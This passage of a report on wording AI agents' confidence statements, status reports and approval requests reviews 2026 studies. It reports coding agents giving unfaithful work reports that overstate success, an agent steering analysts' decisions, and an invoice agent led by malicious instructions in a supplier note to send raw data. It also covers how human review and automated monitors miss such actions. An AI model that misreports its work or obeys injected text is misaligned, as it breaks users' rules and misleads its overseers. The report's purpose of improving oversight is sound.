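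To estimate the risk, the researchers multiplied two rates: how often people relied on strongly worded replies, and how often such replies were wrong. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were:

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
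| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty, compared with about 4% in English. The extra hedging didn't protect readers, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. They probably took the Japanese hedges as ordinary politeness. A company that translates its alerts therefore needs to test the confidence wording in each language rather than assume that a correct translation has the same effect.

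People also tend to rely even more on an answer with no confidence wording than on one that expresses strong confidence, so designers shouldn't expect removing an untested confidence statement to make operators more careful.

The risk figures are rough because they combine wrong answers from a school and professional knowledge test with reliance rates from geography questions. Participants also judged the opening words without seeing an answer. An operator usually has an answer and a task history, and sometimes a ledger, any of which may matter more than the hedge.

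### Whether models' hedges match their accuracy

Getting people to respond to hedges is useful only if the hedges carry information. Tao and colleagues tested this by asking models short factual questions and converting the wording of each answer into a confidence score. They trained the converter on ratings from people who had judged how confident thousands of such sentences sounded. They then sorted the answers into groups by score and calculated the calibration error:

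> calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence)

If every answer sounds 90% certain and only 40% are right, the error is 0.5. A perfect match would give zero.

The researchers also used a ranking score to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is expressed with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the calibration error, then the ranking score, for three models on a difficult set of questions.

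| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

An instruction to hedge greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's results and made almost no difference to GPT-5's. Asking for a number helped separate GPT-5's right answers from its wrong ones, but with Claude Sonnet 4 this worked no better than chance. So a designer can't choose between a model's words and its numbers on general principles. The experiments tested 2025 models on trivia questions, so the only safe way to learn how a newer model performs on invoices is to test it on them.

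A hedge can also mean different things in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agreed. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same hedge on other sets.

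The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 12 to 29 points on other datasets, depending on the model. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 to 26 points. An operator who has learned what "probably" means when an agent matches invoices could therefore be misled when the same agent starts reviewing contracts.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained models to hedge according to how much their repeated answers agreed. Before training, the match between hedges and agreement scored 0.52 to 0.53 for three small models, where 0.5 means no relationship. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.55–0.59, and the better of two training methods raised it to 0.71–0.79. Training like this can make a model's hedges reflect its own inconsistency, but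 a wrong answer that the model gives every time would still be described as "certain".

Some designers might let a statistical monitor calculate the probability and use a language model only to put it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this task. The models saw simulated predictions and chose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices were on average within 8 percentage points of the middle of the range that experts assign to each phrase. Seven other models, most of them small, had average errors between 24 and 41 points.

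Every model did worse when it had to describe how uncertain the prediction itself was. The models kept using phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data showed. Giving them the exact figures instead of raw samples didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the phrase. Ordinary software can look up a phrase in a fixed table without error, so using a language model for this step adds unnecessary risk.

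### From a monitor score to a sentence

This example shows how a designer might write the confidence statement for the Northgate payment, which the monitor has given a risk score of 0.87. All the figures are invented, but the method would work with real ones.

The score means only that the monitor rated this payment riskier than one with a score of 0.80, and is not yet a probability. To find out how often such payments go wrong, the designer needs a record of past cases. Suppose the company investigated all 120 payments that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 in the past six months and found that 36 of them, or 30%, were going to the wrong account. Printing the raw score as "87% risk" would nearly triple the true figure, and operators who acted on it would find seven in ten of their phone calls unnecessary.

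With 120 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 39%, so the wording should be no more precise than "about 30%". If there were only 10 cases and 3 had gone wrong, the plausible range would be 11% to 60%, so it would be more honest to give the bare count, "3 of 10", than a percentage.

As the word for 30%, Kent's scale gives "probably not" and the climate panel's gives "unlikely". Eikema and colleagues' table for language models, based on the averages in Vogel's review, also gives "unlikely". Both phrases direct attention to the chance that nothing is wrong, when the operator has £48,200 at stake and could settle the question with a phone call. "Possible" is a better choice here. It is one of the vaguest words in the research, but the number beside it limits how far operators can misread it.

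The statement also needs a reference, meaning the set of cases that the percentage describes, and a reason that the operator can check. The ledger supplies the reason, because it records when someone added the bank account. The designer can put these together as follows:

> This payment of £48,200 to Northgate Paper uses a bank account added today. There is about a 30% chance that the account is wrong, based on 36 of 120 past payments with similar scores. Call the supplier on the number in the ledger before approving the payment.

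An operator can read this in about eight seconds. The percentage clearly refers to the account rather than to the invoice match or the monitor's general accuracy.

The sentence would still mislead if it were based on poor records. If the company had investigated only the payments that operators already found suspicious, the 120 cases would include too many bad ones and the 30% figure would be too high. The figure would also go out of date if the company replaced the monitor or took on many new suppliers. Someone has to recalculate it regularly and check that about 30% of the payments carrying this statement turn out to be wrong.

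### Words alone, numbers alone or both

Words alone are quick to read, feel natural to most people, and don't suggest a calculation that nobody made. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which doctors preferred to give probabilities in words, while their patients preferred to receive them as numbers. An operator, like a patient, has to act on someone else's estimate. Words alone make sense when operators have learned a small set of them through practice, as the students did in the experiments on alarms graded by likelihood.

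Numbers alone have the advantage of being precise and easy to compare. However, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's own numerical estimates are often overconfident, so a precise number can still be wrong. Numbers can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Ulmer and colleagues note that readers take round figures such as 65% as approximate but expect a figure such as 52% to be exact. The agent's earlier claim to be "92% confident" in the supplier's name would therefore need far better evidence than "about 90%" would.

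Using both words and numbers has the most direct experimental support. However, neither Wintle and colleagues nor the 2009 climate experiment had a group that saw numbers without words, so they can't show that the word adds anything. Participants also had to state the intended range while it was printed in front of them, which is easier than using it to make a good decision. The forecast experiment described earlier, in which adding a probability improved decisions about salting roads, is better evidence that numbers help people act.

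Experience from one workplace also supports combining words and numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would mistake the numbers for scientific measurements, but they got used to the format. The head of the trial reported that it drew more attention to the judgements, although he was assessing his own project and had no comparison group.

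For agent alerts, the number and its reference should do most of the work, and the word can serve as a label that operators recognise at a glance. This only applies when a tested number exists. A new monitor has no track record, and printing "possible" or "high confidence" would hide that fact. The designer can state it instead:

> £48,200 to Northgate Paper, bank account added today. We don't yet know how often this type of alert is right. Call the supplier on the number in the ledger before approving.

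## Experiments on agents' status and progress reports

An operator who returns to a finished task has to judge it from the agent's report and a record of its steps. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well people do this. Most were small, but the participants judged the work of real agents, so the findings apply to agent messages more directly than results from studies of cockpits or control rooms.

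### The order that listed three items

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its screen shows a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and, when the task ends, a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

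In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a pizza to a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still produced a wrong result. The result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

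The one failed pizza order came from a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. The participant took the record of an action as evidence of its result, as operators did with the valve light at Three Mile Island.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

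Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the log only if something in the answer seemed wrong. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three ways to summarise a run

The researchers then made three shorter displays and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

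| Design | Wrong results judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8.7 minutes |

Each design came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not whether the agent carried out each step properly. Some accepted a wrong result because the display offered inconclusive evidence for it.

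Some people couldn't connect the specification's list of requirements to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other designs. One participant still ranked the specification first because it was the only design that showed what the agent had failed to find.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if unknown, or a red cross if contradicted, and readers could click through to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the standard log and four with the new interface. Half of the results were wrong.

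The table gives Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Standard log | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
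| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

With the new interface, people who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. They didn't find more errors. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, and the new one led to two more correct judgements because people rejected a correct result two fewer times.

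The change in confidence matters more for alert wording. With the standard log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Each tick showed only what the agent had reported, but it looked as if the requirement had been verified. One participant said that a tick made the system seem 100% confident.

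Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. But a larger experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), found similar misplaced confidence. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. They were often highly confident even when they had missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

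### When an honest report still steers the reader

An entirely accurate report can still determine what its reader decides. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, released by Anthropic in October 2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect. Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

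The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants didn't know its preference had been assigned.

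Participants went with the agent's preference in 86% of these decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments in their justifications, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent also had an assigned preference on the final recommendation, but the direct effect of that preference was about 17 percentage points and not statistically significant. Its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who reads only the recommendation would miss most of the agent's influence.

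KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no view yet, which makes their agreement less surprising. But when participants had already chosen and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

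The trial used one task with synthetic data, and its participants were new to agriculture. Its agent also had instructions to argue for one side. Ordinary agents don't have such instructions, but they may still lean consistently in one direction. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The trial tested advice rather than status reports, and the analysts heard it while they could still choose differently. A status report usually arrives after the agent has acted on its choice, so an operator who disagrees has to notice the choice and then reopen it. Deference could well be stronger then, but the trial didn't test this.

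For a report that the agent writes, the trial suggests naming any choice that could change the outcome, together with the alternative. Turner proposes something similar for data analysis, with standing instructions that make the agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. The invoice agent could report a doubtful match like this:

> Invoice 4502 was matched to order 318 because the amounts agree, but the delivery date fits order 322 better. If 322 is the right order, the invoice is £640 too high.

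The assumptions in the Magentic-UI specification served the same purpose. Participants praised them, and a few used them to find errors. But operators would soon stop reading a list of every small choice, so the invoice agent should list only the choices that affect what the company pays.

### Six status words

A status report needs to say more than "done" because coding agents sometimes overstate their success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real working sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated success.

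In one case, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist in time, although nobody had checked whether the code worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

Asking an agent for an honest account is not enough to prevent misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to report how they had scoped their file reviews, but some still falsely claimed a complete review. These agents missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

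The following terms distinguish between what the agent did, what it reported and what someone else confirmed. They are inferred from these experiments, and no one has tested whether operators understand them as intended or make better decisions with them.

| Status | When to use it | What to show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The agent started an action, and no result has come back | The action and the time |
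| Reported done | The agent reports success, and nothing else confirms it | A link to the result |
| Checked | Other software or a person compared the result with a record the agent can't edit | What they compared, and with which record |
| Waiting for you | Work will continue once the operator answers | The question and the deadline |
| Blocked | Work has stopped for a reason that an answer from the operator won't fix | The cause and who can remove it |
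| Unknown | No current evidence shows what state the work is in | The time of the last evidence |

Ordinary software should assign the labels "Checked" and "Reported done", using the tool log and outside records. If the agent chose them, "Checked" would soon mean no more than "Reported done". "Checked" must also be followed by what was checked, because Yang and colleagues found success claims that went beyond the evidence even when the agent had made real edits and passed real tests. For example, a test may have covered an older version of the file or fewer conditions than the report implies.

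This set has no separate word for a check that contradicts the agent's report. That result belongs under "Waiting for you", with both values shown, such as "Log: 3 items. Cart: 2 items." A check that failed to run belongs under "Unknown", since a missing result is not evidence of an error.

The label "Checked" could make operators too confident, as the green ticks did, especially if the check covered only part of the work. Operators may also confuse "Attempted" with "Reported done", just as readers of safety signs disagree about WARNING and CAUTION. If a test showed this confusion, a designer could merge the two labels into "Not checked" with little loss, since in both cases the operator has no independent evidence of success.

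### The invoice agent's status line, rewritten

The invoice agent's original report read:

> March run: 212 of 214 invoices reconciled. 2 waiting for review.

With invented figures for the same run, the six words give:

> Of the 214 invoices in the March run, 2 are waiting for you and need your attention by 16:00, 2 are blocked, and 1 has an unknown status. Another 3 were attempted, 26 were reported done, and 180 were checked and have totals that match their orders.

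The original "212 reconciled" included 32 invoices that nobody had confirmed. It also combined five of the categories above, and only the invoices waiting for the operator were listed separately. For the other 180 invoices, the new line now claims only that the totals match.

The items that need a response come first, in case the screen cuts off the end of the line. But the report is now about twice as long and contains seven numbers besides the time, so operators may skim it. Leaving out empty categories would help on a normal day:

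> March run, 214 invoices. Waiting for you: 2, by 16:00. Checked: 212 (totals match orders).

An operator used to this short version would also have some chance of noticing when "Unknown" appeared in it.

### Detail that reveals errors, and summaries that people read

Participants in the study of summary designs compared the designs with the full log. They wanted the log's detail but disliked reading it. On average, they ranked it last for overall preference, though those who also ranked the displays for usefulness in checking an answer put it first.

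*HANSEL* (2026) explains part of why web agents' work is hard to check. A shopping agent may repeat a search many times and move back and forth between pages, and the log records all of these clicks even though none contributed to the answer. A language model's summary is shorter but may not faithfully describe what happened. The paper also criticises existing tools for treating verification as passive reading.

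Cutting a log to a fixed length doesn't solve this, because the cut may remove the line that exposes an error. In the pizza order, even the complete log was wrong, so an accurate summary would have repeated the mistake. The useful detail was the number of items in the cart. A designer can therefore start with the most important claims, show the outside evidence for each, and leave the rest of the log a click away.

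Software can do some of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and tool results. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed problems against false flags. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. More than a third of the reports had a problem, so flags from such a detector should usually be right, unlike alerts about very rare dangers. But the detector relies on the agent's own records, so it could pass a report that matches a faulty log.

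The operator still needs a practical way to check whatever remains unconfirmed. Mitchell and colleagues observe that interfaces display instructions to "review" and "double-check" agents' work but give people almost no way to do so. Clicking "Reported done: 26" in the rewritten status line could open each invoice beside its order, with any difference in amount marked.

### Operators who look in only now and then

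Few operators watch an agent from start to finish. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time and did most of their oversight afterwards. Participants in the opening Magentic-UI study wanted to leave a task running and return later. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when something happened.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface for this pattern of work. The operator should be able to understand a task's current state without reading its history, use familiar controls that stay in place, and see at once if the task is blocked. Questions that can wait stay quietly available, while urgent ones get a stronger signal. In the prototype, Orvlet, each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen that fades after three seconds if the task needs no attention.

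The proposal is based on design principles and a prototype rather than an experiment with operators. The prototype handles tasks such as playing music, running a countdown and comparing share prices, where missing a change does little harm. For payments, it makes sense for "Checked" to fade, but a "Waiting for you" status with a deadline should stay prominent until someone deals with it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that when there are many tasks at once, grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one.

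The status line could also help a returning operator by showing what has changed. Some Magentic-UI participants asked for this when the agent revised its plan, because they couldn't easily see how the new plan differed from the old one. For the invoice run, the update might be:

> Since 11:40: 58 more invoices checked, 1 newly blocked (Northgate's order file failed to load). Still waiting for you: 2, by 16:00.

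The last sentence deliberately repeats the two unanswered requests. An update that listed only changes would drop them once the operator had seen them, even if the operator had not replied.

Someone who checks on an agent twice a day can also mistake an old status for a current one. If the agent crashed at noon, the screen could still show "Attempted: 3" at five o'clock. The software should change such entries to "Unknown" after a set time without new evidence, and show when the last evidence arrived. The right interval depends on the task. A bank might take a day to confirm a payment, but a file that hasn't loaded after ten minutes has probably failed.

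## Experiments on approval requests and escalation flags

Unlike most status reports, an approval request arrives before the agent acts, so an operator who spots a problem can still prevent it. In three experiments from 2026, people stopped as few as 14% and as many as 76% of the harmful or unrequested actions. The experiments differed in what the requests showed, how rare the bad ones were, and what else people had to do at the time.

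### A harmless-looking request that breaks the user's rule

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing malicious instructions, copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An operator who sees only the request can't tell that sending the file would break the user's rule.

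Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. The experiment included both kinds and compared four approval screens:

| Screen | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action |
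| Exact action | The description and the precise details, such as the file and the recipient |
| Full log | All of that, the user's original instructions, and every earlier step in time order |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the full log, organised around what the action would do |

The consequence screen followed four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The original restriction appears word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
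2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient that separate software recorded, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter.
4. Keep every claim checkable. Each claim links to the log entries behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

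In the auditor example, the statement sat directly above the decision buttons. It began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and then gave the effect: "The proposed send would transfer that artifact to the approved auditor." The screen highlighted the two log entries that supported the statement but didn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction to send summary totals only.

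That wording is ambiguous, because a file of summary totals is also built from raw invoice rows. A careful reviewer would need to open the log entries to find out whether the agent had copied the rows or only totalled them. "This file lists 214 individual invoices" would answer the question without another click, if the software can verify it.

### What the four screens achieved

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 people used each screen. After two practice trials, each person approved or denied 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious, and some came at the end of a 12-step task. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of malicious requests that people approved.

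| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

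People denied more legitimate requests as the screens showed more information, so some of the fall in unsafe approvals could come from general caution. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people distinguish unsafe requests from legitimate ones, separately from how cautious they are. If we count a denied unsafe request as a hit and a denied legitimate one as a false alarm, sensitivity rises from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.6 with the full log and 1.8 with the consequence screen, so people did get better at telling the two apart.

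Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts appeared on the consequence screen. Adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios reduced the second drop to 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. That range includes no difference, and with only 20 people per screen, the experiment couldn't settle whether organising the facts prevents unsafe approvals.

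The evidence on speed is slightly better. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the full log, and the interval for the difference just excludes zero. Their stated confidence was also a little more accurate. In the Magentic-UI study, by contrast, green ticks made people more confident in wrong results. But the ticks were sometimes wrong, whereas Hossain and colleagues showed only correct consequence statements. They suggest testing deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to see whether reviewers catch them.

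The consequence screen did no better than the full log when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, so the researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead. With so few cases, the true effect could be positive or negative.

Consequence screens add safety, but they would also take more of an operator's time and block more legitimate work. For the monitor that raises 209 alerts a day, 9 of them true, reviewing every alert at the median times above would take 57 minutes with plain prompts and 1 hour 56 minutes with consequence screens. If the operator denied legitimate requests as often as the volunteers did, they would wrongly block about 17 of the 200 harmless actions with plain prompts and 28 with consequence screens.

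### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment in which people caught far fewer dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

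The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so human review would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

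The sample is large enough to put the testers' catch rate between about 12% and 16%, but people could well be more careful with their own files. The testers did not own the code, and some may have reasoned that damage to a test environment didn't matter.

Anthropic also published the result, along with the fact that users approve 97% of requests in live use, to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The announcement doesn't include the share of harmless requests that the check or the testers blocked in this experiment, so we can't calculate sensitivity as we did for the four screens. That share matters because a check that blocked every request would catch 100% of dangerous commands.

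In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constant approvals. But Willison points out that auto mode's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about its defence against malicious instructions. A chart caption reproduced in the commentary calls the participants "paid developers", while Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, so their experience with such commands is unclear.

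The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but differences between participants could also explain it. People who click through requests quickly will see more of them in a session. If the dangerous command appeared at a set time rather than after a random number of requests, the group with 50 or more earlier requests would include more fast clickers. The announcement doesn't describe how the experimenters chose when the command appeared.

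The experiment's main limit as evidence on alert wording is that Anthropic never varied the wording. It measured how often people caught a dangerous command in one kind of request, so it can't be used to judge whether a clearer request would have helped them.

### Why the two results are so far apart

With the plain prompt, the volunteers in the four-screen study stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The most obvious reason is that unsafe requests made up half of what the volunteers saw, while each tester saw only one in a session. People are more likely to miss dangers they rarely see.

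A browser game falls between these extremes. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. That is a larger share than the volunteers caught with the plain prompt, even though threats were less common in the game. The frequency of threats therefore can't explain every difference, although the game also differed from the experiment in its commands, its scoring and the people who chose to play.

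How people understood their task probably matters too. The volunteers and the players only had to decide whether to allow each action, while the testers were trying to complete a coding task that the requests interrupted. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people busy with everyday and professional tasks noticed that someone had compromised their agent. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to verify.

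Repetition explains less of the gap. Some testers saw more than 50 requests, while the volunteers saw 14, including practice. But even the testers who saw the dangerous command early refused it only about 17% of the time.

The testers' command was clearly dangerous, whereas two-thirds of the unsafe requests in the four-screen study made sense only in light of earlier steps. Even though their problem looks easier, the testers did worse, which suggests that many of them didn't read the request closely enough for its content to matter.

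No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap. Like the testers, operators at work usually encounter rare dangers while busy with something else, so a designer should expect a live catch rate closer to 14% than to 76% unless a test with their own operators shows otherwise. The consequence screen might still help, but only if something gets operators to stop and read it.

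### When people write the rules in advance

Another way to protect people from constant requests is to let them decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which a personal assistant took 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other 7, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

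One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and requested approval for the other 10. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
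|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than asking every time (interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. It was also uncertain how much time the rules saved, because writing them took time.

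The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. They often approved the requests when they arrived. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this method, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every private-data action in the simulation without stopping any required work, but 23 of the 35 people with rules chose "ask" for that category.

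People with rules also approved more of the unrequested actions they were asked about (67%, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action). The study can't show why. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. However, people with rules saw requests only for categories they had set to "ask", so the groups weren't deciding on quite the same actions.

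Automatic review also complicates the explanation based on frequency, because filtering out harmless requests doesn't necessarily make people suspicious of the rest. The model referred all 7 unrequested actions to people, so 70% of the requests they saw were for something the user hadn't asked for. People still approved 46% of those unrequested actions.

The wording may have contributed, but Yan kept it the same in all three groups and so couldn't measure its effect. A description such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" gave the action and the amount but not that the user had never requested insurance, so participants had to compare each action with the day's tasks themselves. Some approvals may also have been reasonable, because a person can welcome insurance they didn't ask for. Among people who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21%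 approved a public post about the trip.

Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering a narrower rule after repeated approvals. For example, an operator who has approved thirty small freight surcharges could agree to allow any surcharge under £200 from a known supplier. The operator would then no longer have to review those surcharges and could focus on larger ones.

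### Which requests should reach the operator

Software can also block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their consequence screen as a gate that stopped any action it judged to be a violation or lacked the evidence to judge. Two small open models worked through tasks that contained malicious instructions. The gate reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 and 58 out of 120 to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

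In a separate check, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. About 95% of its alerts were correct, partly because half of the test cases were violations. If only one action in a thousand were a violation, about 2% of its alerts would be correct, so the monitor should check only the actions with serious consequences.

The monitor reports "unknown" separately from "violation", which matters when records are incomplete. In a test with part of the event log missing, blocking every unknown case reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues propose sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The software would block clear violations, and the operator would review cases where human knowledge might help.

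### The invoice agent's flag, rewritten

The invoice agent's original escalation flag was:

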